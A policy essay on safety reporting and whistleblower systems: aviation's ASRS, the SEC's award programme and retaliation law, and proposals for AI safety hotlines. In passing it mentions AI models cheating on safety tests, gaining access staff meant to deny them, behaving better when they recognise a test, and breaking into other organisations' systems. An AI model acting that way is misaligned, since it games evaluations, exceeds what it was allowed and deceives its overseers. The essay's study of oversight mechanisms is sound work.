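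It is even harder to measure how many accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA concedes that the number is unknowable. NASA points to several reforms that drew on ASRS reports, including a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But the FAA made other changes after the TWA crash, and it considers the most important one to be requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Accidents in which a crew flies a working plane into the ground have since fallen from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The FAA gives much of the credit to the warning equipment, and nobody can say how much ASRS contributed.

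### Reporting inside an airline

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which collects reports from their own staff. The company, the union and the FAA sign an agreement and review the reports together, and people who report their mistakes receive limited immunity from discipline. An ASAP can solve problems specific to one airline, such as a badly written checklist, that might never produce enough reports to be noticed in a national system. The reviewers also work for organisations that can act on a problem, whereas NASA can only write to those organisations.

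But a company that learns of its own failings has reasons to keep them quiet. NASA's paper warns that fear of legal and financial liability can distort an internal investigation, even when staff have some immunity. Managers may be tempted to suppress a report that makes the company look bad or would help a competitor. And if the airline does not share what it learns, other airlines can repeat the mistake, as happened in 1974, when United's internal programme worked as intended but passengers on a TWA flight still died.

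Airlines now forward reports from their own programmes to ASRS. NASA expected 126,000 reports a year in 2025, with about 107,100 (85%) forwarded by airlines and only about 18,900 sent directly by individuals. So most people whose accounts reach ASRS have already told their employer. The independent channel matters most to people whose company has no programme, or who do not trust the one it has.

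### The missing bolts at Boeing

In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused emergency exit) blew out of a Boeing 737 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries. The NTSB found in June 2025 that four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing when the airline received the plane.

The pilots could not have known from the cockpit that the bolts were missing. The people who built and inspected the plane were best placed to notice, but ASRS is much less useful to them. It accepts reports from anyone, and the waiver of FAA penalties might have helped a mechanic who had forgotten to replace a bolt. The waiver would not help a colleague who saw that the bolts were missing but had done nothing wrong, because she would have no FAA penalty to fear. Any retaliation she feared would come from her employer, and neither NASA nor the FAA's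 circular can stop a manufacturer from dismissing her.

Removing her name might not hide her identity either. Thousands of pilots use a large airport, but only a few people work on a particular part of a particular plane. If NASA sent an alert to the manufacturer, her managers might guess who wrote the report. If the analysts removed enough detail to prevent this, the manufacturer might not know which plane to inspect.

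She would also want someone to ground the plane, which NASA has no power to do. If her managers had knowingly skipped an inspection, the FAA would want evidence against them, but the rules generally bar it from using ASRS reports in enforcement cases. She would be better off with a tip line backed by a law that protected her job.

Mechanics sent only 289 of the 11,992 reports that ASRS received in June 2026. A high total can therefore include very few reports from a group that sees hazards nobody else does. The low count doesn't prove that mechanics are keeping quiet, because it doesn't measure how many of them had something to report.

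### Which conditions hold for AI developers

An AI engineer is more like an aircraft factory worker than a pilot, so proposals for an AI version of ASRS have to deal with several differences between the two industries.

ASRS benefits from the large number of similar events in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same routes into the same airports, so an analyst who reads that a chart misled one pilot can look for others who made the same mistake. AI developers probably have recurring near misses too, such as models that cheat on a safety test or gain access to systems that staff meant to keep them out of. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so an analyst would have far fewer reports to compare, and removing names would often not hide who sent them.

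Airlines also share procedures. They compete for passengers, but they use the same runways and controllers, and they all benefit when a misleading chart is reported and fixed. AI developers, by contrast, write their own safety policies and guard their training methods. An analyst would have to remove trade secrets from a report while leaving enough detail for competitors to learn from it. This could work for a flaw in a safety test or software that several companies use, but it would be much harder for a failure caused by one company's secret training method.

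Aviation differs most clearly from AI in that pilots need licences. The FAA can encourage pilots to report by offering leniency, because it controls the penalty they fear. AI engineers do not need a licence to train a model, and a regulator cannot waive a dismissal or the loss of unvested shares. A regulator could offer leniency to companies that promptly reported their own lapses, much as the FAA does for staff through the airline programmes, but this would not help an engineer whose managers wanted to hide the lapse. An airline-style programme would also need someone to represent staff, as the union does in aviation.

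The FAA's protection for people who report does not cover deliberate violations either, and many of the worries behind the 2024 letter concern deliberate decisions. An engineer who accidentally gives a model too much access has made the kind of mistake ASRS was built to collect, but an executive who releases a model before the safety tests are finished has made a deliberate choice. Sharing the lesson with other companies would be of limited use, since they already know they should finish their tests.

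NASA's role would be easier to copy. An AI reporting system could send reports to an organization with technical expertise and no power to punish, and $3 million a year is small by the AI industry's standards. Trust would take longer to build. NASA already had a reputation in aviation, and representatives of the people who would send reports helped it design the system.

Even a trusted recipient needs someone to send its warnings to. After the TWA crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install new equipment and changed the instructions controllers give pilots. California and New York can demand incident reports from large AI developers, but they do not set common technical rules for training and testing models the way the FAA does for flying. In those states, the effect of an alert from an AI version of ASRS would depend largely on whether developers were willing to act on it.

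## How do whistleblower programmes in finance work, and what have they achieved?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can compel a company to hand over documents, take it to court and make it pay, whereas an alert from the Aviation Safety Reporting System is only a request to act. The SEC also rewards the people whose tips led to the case. Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme, a tip line, in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

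### How a tip becomes a case

The U.S. Code's *§ 78u–6*, the part of Dodd-Frank that set up the SEC's programme, defines a whistleblower as a person who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws in the form the agency requires. Two or more people can report jointly. An accountant who discovers that her employer has been recording sales that never took place can qualify by reporting it. So can an outsider who spots the same fraud by studying the company's published accounts, because the statute accepts independent analysis as well as inside knowledge.

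To earn an award, a whistleblower must volunteer information that the SEC does not already have. It turns down people who come forward only after it has asked them about the subject, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The statute also excludes several groups, including employees of regulators and law enforcement bodies and anyone convicted of a crime related to the case.

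The accountant can report anonymously, but she then needs a lawyer if she wants an award. The SEC's draft rules (2010) proposed that the lawyer certify that they had checked the client's identity, and that whistleblowers submit their information under penalty of perjury, to discourage false reports. The SEC's final rules (2011) took effect in August 2011. The accountant must still give the SEC her name before it pays her, and her report is then confidential rather than anonymous.

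SEC staff may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to identify a whistleblower, but they may have to give it to a defendant once a public case begins. They can also share it with the Justice Department, other regulators and foreign authorities. Most American recipients must keep it confidential too, while foreign authorities give whatever assurances of confidentiality the SEC considers appropriate.

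SEC staff sort the tips and pass promising ones to investigators, who may open a new case or use the information in an existing one. Good whistleblowers often keep working with the investigators. In one case from the 2025 report, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions between many companies, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence). In another, several whistleblowers met investigators many times, and some suffered hardship because they had reported.

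If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC normally posts a notice on its website inviting people to claim an award. Staff make a preliminary recommendation before the Commission decides. A claimant who gets nothing can appeal to a federal court within 30 days, but one who wants a larger award cannot appeal if the amount is within the limits Congress set.

### How the SEC calculates an award

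A whistleblower award must be between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. If the SEC collects $20 million, the award must be between $2 million and $6 million. If two people qualify, they share that sum.

The percentage applies only to money collected, so a whistleblower may receive little or nothing even if the SEC wins the case. If a court orders a fraudster to pay $20 million and the SEC recovers only $500,000, the award is between $50,000 and $150,000. The whistleblower who helped with the complicated transactions won an award in September 2025 but received no payment, because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

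Whistleblowers in smaller cases usually receive the full 30%. Under rules in force since December 2020, the SEC starts from that figure if it does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing that counts against her. If the SEC collects $10 million, she can normally expect $3 million. The $20 million case is too large for this rule, because 30% would be $6 million.

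In larger cases, the SEC bases the award mainly on how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It may pay more if she first used her company's own reporting system, although she does not have to. It may pay less if she took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, it reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in or benefited from the wrongdoing, and eight for delay.

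The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund made up of sanctions collected from people who broke the securities laws. The fund held about $319 million at the end of that year. It receives only sanctions that the agency does not distribute to victims, so paying whistleblowers does not reduce what defrauded investors get back.

### Contracts that keep people from the SEC

An employee who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not realise that she can still talk to the SEC. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation. According to the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, this includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement over such communications. The rule makes an exception for some information that lawyers hold about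 their clients. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff can also speak to her without first asking her company's lawyers. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts relied on this rule.

The SEC used the rule against J.P. Morgan Securities in January 2024. From March 2020 to July 2023, the firm had regularly asked retail clients to sign confidential release agreements when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative. The firm agreed to pay $18 million, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). Because the agreements restricted customers, the case also shows that the rule covers people who don't work for the company.

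Penalties have varied widely. The engineering company KBR paid $130,000 in the first case about a confidentiality agreement, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Enforcement has continued under the Trump administration. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cited an order against the shoe retailer Foot Locker as evidence that companies could not dismiss the issue as a preoccupation of the previous SEC chairman.

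Rule 21F-17 covers only conversations with the SEC about securities violations, so it does not stop a company from enforcing the same contract against someone who goes to a newspaper or an independent safety organisation.

### Two laws against retaliation

Even if a company cannot stop an employee from contacting the SEC, it might try to fire her for it. Two federal laws forbid this, and which one protects her depends largely on whom she told.

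The older law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or their own supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can win her job back, along with lost pay and other compensation.

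Dodd-Frank is more generous. An employee can go straight to a federal court, usually has several years to do so, and can recover twice her lost pay. But it defines a whistleblower only as someone who gives information to the SEC.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who meet the statute's definition of a whistleblower. Paul Somers did not meet it because he had not told the SEC about his concerns before he lost his job. Digital Realty, a property company where he was a vice president, dismissed him after he told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. He had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. His lawyers reasonably argued that he was protected because Dodd-Frank forbids employers to punish whistleblowers for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley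 protects, which include reports to a supervisor.

The SEC may increase an employee's award if she reports internally first, but she loses the stronger protection if her managers dismiss her before she has contacted the agency. She can keep that protection by informing the SEC before she tells her employer, or at the same time. Many employees will not know that, and some would regard going to the authorities first as disloyal.

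Proving why an employer dismissed someone is often the hardest part of a retaliation case. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports in their favour. UBS dismissed him in 2012, saying it was cutting jobs. A jury found for Murray under Sarbanes-Oxley, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors Murray had to prove the bank meant to retaliate.

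In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove this. An employee need only show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A manager who bears her no ill will could therefore break the law by dismissing her because clients are nervous about what she reported. In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a different flaw in the jury instructions.

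### How many tips lead to an award

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the 2026 fiscal year and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The table gives the figures for the last four fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the same two people | Awards | Recipients | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
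| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | over $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | over $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | no figure | over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Much of the apparent growth in tips came from two individuals. Without them, the SEC received roughly 11,000 tips in each of 2023 and 2024, slightly fewer than the 12,322 in 2022. Tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000 in 2025. More recently, Jarvis (2026) reported in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblower lawyers say artificial intelligence is causing a surge in tips. Each tip takes time to read, so someone who floods a tip line can delay responses to everyone else.

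Annual award totals vary widely because a single big case can dominate a year. One award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) ranked that year's $255 million as the third-highest total so far, although it went to only 47 people.

The SEC does not publish the share of tips that lead to an award. Dividing the 65 award recipients in 2026 by that year's tips gives 0.25%. But investigations take years, so most of those recipients probably sent their tips when the SEC was receiving far fewer. Dividing by the 2022 total instead gives about 0.5%. Both figures are approximate because some people send several tips and others share an award, but the true share is very likely below 1%.

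A useful tip may earn nothing, for example if it leads to a sanction of $800,000, which is below the threshold for an award. People who go on to claim an award have much better odds than tipsters overall. In 2025, the SEC made awards to 48 people and turned down 275, so about 15% succeeded. Many of the others had sent information that investigators never received or did not use.

Every award also depends on the SEC bringing a case, and it has been bringing fewer. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year, less than half as many as in 2023. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that such counts were important but "not the only or most telling measures" of the agency's work. That is fair, since one serious fraud case can matter more than a dozen cases over late filings. But a whistleblower at a large company may still worry, because fewer than 7% of the SEC's stand-alone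 cases in 2026 were against public companies and their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013, according to Cornerstone Research figures in Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

### What researchers have found

Large awards show that the SEC values some of the information it receives, but not whether whistleblowers reduce fraud or whether people would have reported without the money. Economists and accounting researchers have studied both questions.

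*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also detected a considerable number. These figures cover only discovered frauds, and employees may be better or worse at exposing the kinds that stay hidden.

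Evidence from the same study hints that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered, generally between 15% and 30%. These rewards are available much more often in health care than in other industries because the government pays for a great deal of American health care. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the study, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. This is a correlation, and health-care staff may notice fraud more easily, for example because they have to falsify patients' records themselves.

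*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides the best causal evidence on rewards. It also studies lawsuits under the False Claims Act, using court rulings that made rewards more attractive in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentives improved, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and more ended in settlements. If bigger rewards had mostly attracted people with weak cases, the share of successful lawsuits should have fallen.

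The comparison supports a causal conclusion only if the regions would have followed similar trends without the rulings. It also concerns fraud against the government, where the loss is in dollars and a court can order the company to repay it. It is much weaker evidence about whether money would persuade someone to report a danger that has not yet caused any harm.

Other studies examine how companies behave after someone speaks up. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing*, compared companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley with similar companies that had faced none. After the complaints, the first group became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax. Comparing changes over time in both groups rules out some other explanations, such as a general improvement in accounting. The results are consistent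 with deterrence but don't prove it, because employees may be most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and it might have declined afterwards anyway.

Whistleblowers also seem to help the authorities win enforcement cases. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) compared cases that involved an employee whistleblower with cases that did not. Those with a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Good evidence from insiders could explain this, but employees may also be more willing to risk their careers over the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but their finding remains a correlation.

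Most employees who report wrongdoing tell their company and never contact a regulator. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained more than a million such internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. As with aviation reports, a high count can mean that staff trust the system, and well-managed companies probably have both trusting staff and fewer lawsuits. The study suggests that a rise in complaints need not alarm managers, but it does not show that installing a hotline prevents lawsuits.

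### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Most of this research concerns people who decide to report. The SEC's most notorious failure began with someone who reported repeatedly and in detail.

Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that competed with Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York financier. Around 1999, his employer asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's steady returns. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and limit his gains and losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. Markopolos tried to reproduce the results and could not. A strategy tied to the stock market should have lost money when the market fell sharply, but Madoff hardly ever reported a losing month. There were also too few options of the right kind for Madoff to use the strategy he described with so much money.

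Markopolos first went to the SEC in 2000 and kept returning until 2008. His best-known submission, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud* (2005), listed about 30 warning signs. He thought Madoff might be trading illegally on advance knowledge of his other customers' orders. But he thought it much more likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays existing investors with money from new ones.

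Markopolos also observed that the SEC could pay him only if the less likely explanation, insider trading, was correct. Before Dodd-Frank, the agency's rewards covered little else, so he reported the largest Ponzi scheme in history even though he would earn nothing for exposing it.

The SEC looked into Madoff several times. In 2009 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. The report lists six substantive complaints from Markopolos and others between 1992 and 2008, along with three examinations and two investigations. None of the examinations or investigations established whether Madoff was really making the trades. Examiners once drafted a request for independent trading data but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

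In 2006, Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house, which keeps central records of who owns which shares. He later said he had expected them to check the account and catch him. The records would have shown that he did not hold the billions of dollars in shares he claimed, but the investigators never checked them. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when he ran short of money and confessed to his sons. By then, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

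The inspector general found that enforcement staff had discounted Markopolos's evidence partly because he was neither an insider nor an investor. This was a poor reason, because his case rested on arithmetic and public market data that the staff could have checked without trusting him. But several of them were inexperienced and did not understand the options strategy, so they judged the evidence by its source, a competitor's employee who had mentioned a reward.

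Under Dodd-Frank, someone like Markopolos could now claim between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collected, and the statute expressly allows awards for independent analysis. But better rewards would not have helped in 2006, because the SEC already had the tip.

### What the model needs, and what AI risk lacks

An accountant who reports invented sales is reporting an offence that Congress and the SEC defined long ago, but many warnings about AI allege no offence. Even if a company had misled investors about its safety tests, the SEC would investigate only the deception, and might settle the case without deciding whether the model was safe.

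Fraud also usually produces money that an agency can try to recover. A near miss with an AI model might produce none, leaving no money to share with a whistleblower. Even if a law punished the lapse, a fine of exactly $1 million would earn no award under the SEC's formula, which requires sanctions above that amount. AI staff also have large sums at stake. To replace the roughly $1.7 million in OpenAI equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose, the SEC would have to collect at least $5.7 million if it paid him the maximum 30%, and $17 million if it paid 10%. Adding rewards to AI law would therefore require either bigger penalties or another source of money.

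Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty may also encourage them to wait, because longer frauds tend to lead to larger sanctions. The SEC counters this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay. Some of the damage from financial fraud can also be repaired afterwards, and the agency returned about $731 million to harmed investors in the 2026 fiscal year. But nobody could make a stolen model's weights secret again, or compensate people killed in an attack. A reward for AI warnings would have to encourage people to report before the harm occurs, when the value of a warning is hardest to judge.

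The SEC's legal powers would be easier to copy, since a legislature could let an AI regulator demand documents and impose fines. Using those powers well might be harder than in the Madoff case. Investigators could have caught Madoff by asking an independent clearing house what he owned, but no equivalent institution records what AI companies' internal models do. An official with a tip about a worrying test would usually have to get the logs from the company under suspicion, and would need enough expertise to notice if some were missing.

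## What would an AI safety hotline do, and how should it be designed?

The SEC's tip line works best for people who already suspect an offence, but concerns about AI often start with much weaker evidence. Suppose an engineer notices that a new model behaves better when a request looks like a safety test than when it looks like ordinary work. The model may be recognising tests and hiding what it would otherwise do, or she may have worded her twenty prompts badly. She has no violation to report, and she may not want to tell her manager until she is surer.

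Several people have proposed hotlines for AI risks, but only one of the main proposals is meant for someone this unsure. (The word also has an unrelated use. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) is about a hotline that encourages AI agents to report each other.)

### The main proposals

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an advice line in *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), three months after the right-to-warn letter. He thought most early doubts didn't call for a formal right to warn, and wanted volunteers with AI expertise to staff an informal service. The engineer could describe what she had seen and ask whether it was worth worrying about. A volunteer might suggest that she reword the prompts and run the test again. If the pattern disappeared, the matter would end there, with much less trouble for everyone than a formal complaint.

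If the pattern persisted, the volunteer could do little more, because he could not inspect the model or protect her job and would have heard only her side. An advice line is therefore most useful when the caller can then take the concern elsewhere.

Bullock and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, want the government to designate an office or hotline to receive warnings about AI. They worry less about whether employees will speak up than about how officials will respond. They expect that, by default, the government will have no clear chain of command for processing a warning, sharing it securely with decision makers or acting on it. They would set up the office before anyone knows which risks will turn out to be serious, so that the government can respond quickly when it learns of one. The institute's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* adds that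 a well-known default channel would reduce the uncertainty that keeps people quiet.

A third proposal is closer to a safety reporting system. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and partly on public lists of software flaws. Existing databases rely mainly on news coverage, which probably captures a small fraction of incidents. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public could report directly to the hub, describing harm that had happened or situations likely to cause it. Staff would look for patterns and pass their findings to the people who write standards and rules.

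To attract reports, the hub might give contributors earlier or fuller access to its data. Those who refused to share even a redacted version of their own incident would lose this access. This could appeal to a company that wants to learn what went wrong at its competitors, but it offers very little to an individual engineer. Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, based on the budgets of other federal programmes rather than a forecast of how many reports it would receive. Even the lower figure is more than three times what NASA spends on processing ASRS reports, but an AI incident may take much longer to analyse than a pilot's misreading of a chart.

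Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has tried to put something similar into law. In 2024 he and the Republican Thom Tillis introduced a bill for a voluntary database that would include near misses (Mitchell, 2024, *Sens. Warner, Tillis offer bill to bolster tracking of AI-powered cybersecurity incidents*). He returned to the idea in July 2026 with the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026), which would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to set up a channel for voluntary reports and a public database. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. No one needs to have been harmed, so the engineer's discovery might qualify.

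But she might not be able to report it, because the bill lists companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers as the contributors and does not mention individual employees. A civil society group could report on her behalf, but its only evidence would be her word.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the system as modelled on aviation's, but the resemblance is loose. ASRS is open to individuals and shields them from the regulator, whereas the reporting section of Warner's bill does not forbid retaliation or stop regulators from using a report against the company that sent it. Legislators could have added more protection. For example, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill includes an AI incident reporting programme for the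 Pentagon with whistleblower protections.

Warner's bill also looks unlikely to become law soon. AIP's legislative tracker page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors, and the law firm King & Spalding did not expect Congress to pass the bill in its current form before the session ended (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026).

Both hubs would depend heavily on companies volunteering bad news about themselves. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, a commentary in Fortune (2026) praised the disclosures but argued that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system". Reporting could instead be compulsory. A bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* would require developers of the most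 advanced models to report dangerous incidents within seven days. Even then, somebody inside the company would have to recognise the incident and admit to it.

Frazier (2026) has since proposed a second, quite different hotline in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*. Consumers would use an online portal to tell state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, about their experiences with AI products. The portal would be both a tip line and a survey. Frazier accepts that respondents may not be typical, and hopes to reduce the bias by asking for good experiences as well as bad ones. This hotline would not help the engineer, because consumers have never used the model she is worried about.

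### Who runs it

A hotline inside the company connects an engineer with the people who can fix a problem fastest, but they may also be the people she is worried about. An enforcement agency can demand test logs, but it can't easily advise someone who may have broken the rules herself. Croxton and colleagues prefer NIST because it works closely with companies without regulating them. The Federal Aviation Administration gave its reporting system to NASA for much the same reason.

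Warner's bill would undermine this advantage. Another section would require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. If NIST's director found that a company had not complied, he would have to notify the Attorney General, and the company could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A company deciding whether to confide in NIST would have to consider that NIST could also report it. Separate offices that do not share information could handle the two jobs, but neither section requires this.

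A government host can be unstable, too. Lau and colleagues report that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, left in July 2026 after three months. Croxton and colleagues want Congress to establish their hub by statute, so that it would not depend on one organisation's continued support. Even with a statute, Congress would have to fund the hub and the agency would have to find people to run it.

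A charity would be more independent of governments and companies, but callers would reasonably ask who funded it. Callers might doubt its independence if the money came from AI companies, and the companies might dismiss everything it told them if the money came from campaigners who want to slow AI down.

### Who answers

People who have trained or tested similar models are best able to judge the engineer's test, but many of them work for or own shares in her employer or its competitors. A volunteer from a rival company should not hear about her employer's unreleased model. The hotline could reduce this problem by asking callers which company they are worried about before they say anything else, and then choosing a volunteer with no connection to it. Academics and retired engineers would have fewer conflicts of interest, though their knowledge of the newest models might be out of date.

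Besides technical knowledge, hotline staff need a lawyer who can take over the call. The engineer's most urgent question may be whether she can keep a copy of the test results, and she could lose her job if a volunteer answers wrongly. The lawyer's supervision may also bring the volunteers under legal privilege.

Someone must then decide which calls deserve more attention. A hypothetical hotline receives 60 calls a year, of which 6 are serious, meaning that an investigator who knew all the facts would want to act. Its screener catches 80% of the serious calls and wrongly escalates 20% of the rest. On average, she forwards 4.8 of the 6 serious calls and 10.8 of the 54 others. Only 31% of the forwarded calls are serious, even though she judges 80% of all calls correctly, because the other calls outnumber the serious ones nine to one.

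The hotline could add a second, equally accurate screener who judges each call independently. The table shows the results when both screeners must agree to forward a call and when either can forward it alone.

| Rule | Serious calls forwarded (of 6) | Other calls forwarded (of 54) | Share of forwarded calls that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 4.8 | 10.8 | 31% |
| Both must agree | 3.8 | 2.2 | 64% |
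| Either is enough | 5.8 | 19.4 | 23% |

Requiring both screeners to agree before escalating a call more than doubles the share of escalations that are sound, but it misses 36% of the serious calls. Letting either screener escalate a call misses only 4% of them, but it produces about 25 escalations a year instead of 6. The lenient rule is better if escalation means that an expert phones the caller back for an hour, because 25 such calls a year are easy to handle. But if a small regulator has to open an investigation each time, false alarms could take up the staff it needs for the real cases.

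These results depend on the assumptions. If only 2 of the 60 calls were serious, about 12% of the calls a single screener escalated would be serious. A second screener also helps less if she reads the first one's notes and repeats his mistakes. The hotline might gain more from better questions on the first call. If those questions cut wrong escalations from 20% to 10% of non-serious calls, and the screener still caught 80% of serious calls, 47% of escalated calls would be serious.

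False reports would make screening harder. Frazier recommends vetting submissions to his consumer portal for fakes. An employee hotline would need to do the same, because a hoaxer or a competitor could invent a convincing test result. The obvious check is to ask a caller how she knows something, but her answer may reveal who she is.

### When only four people knew

Croxton and colleagues propose letting contributors reveal their names only to hub staff, which would make their reports confidential. The European Commission's whistleblower tool for AI goes further by letting employees send anonymous reports through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate complaints tool requires people to identify themselves.

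The content of a report can reveal who sent it, even if the inbox is secure. Suppose only four people, including the engineer, saw her test result, and her manager learns that someone has reported it. With no other information, he would give each of them a 25% chance of being the reporter. But she had raised the problem in a meeting, so he thinks she is five times as likely to have reported it as any one of the others. The probability that it was her is then 5 ÷ (5 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 63%. If he can rule out one colleague who was on leave, it rises to 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%.

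A manager who merely suspects an employee of making an anonymous report can still give her a worse performance review or leave her out of the next project. Retaliation is hard to prove even when everyone knows who objected, as Sayidali and colleagues argue from the case of the safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. An anonymous reporter usually must also show that her employer suspected her. The manager may also guess wrong and punish a colleague who said nothing.

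The best way to protect the engineer's identity is to enlarge the group of suspects. An official who receives her tip could ask the company for every safety test from the past three months, instead of only the one she described. If forty people had seen at least some of those results, a random guess at the source would be right only 2.5% of the time, and the company might not realise that anyone had reported anything. If the danger wasn't urgent, the hotline could also wait until more people knew about the test.

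Warner's bill could make it easier for a developer to identify the person who reported a safety incident. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing information about the incident, and a developer shown a draft entry might recognise the test. The bill requires NIST to preserve the confidentiality of "any affected party", but does not say whether this includes the person who made the report. Before the engineer sends a report to anyone, an adviser should therefore ask her how many other people know about the result.

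### Passing reports on, and immunity

Staff on an advice line might reasonably break confidentiality if they believed that people were about to die, but they would have to explain this exception at the start of the call, so that callers could decide whether to describe the danger.

A reporting hub is meant to share what it learns, so its rules are more complicated. Under Croxton and colleagues' plan, the hub's staff could follow up credible threats and inform senior officials in the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense. They might also share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues want steps to limit retribution against organisations that report voluntarily, but they don't specify those steps, and a company's lawyers would want to know them before allowing a first report.

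The hub could follow aviation in protecting a report but not the facts behind it. Agencies would promise not to use a company's own report as evidence against it, but a regulator could still act if an employee later gave it proof of the same lapse. Without that limit, a company that expected trouble could gain immunity by reporting first. The protection should also exclude deliberate violations, because a company could otherwise keep skipping safety tests and stay protected by reporting each lapse.

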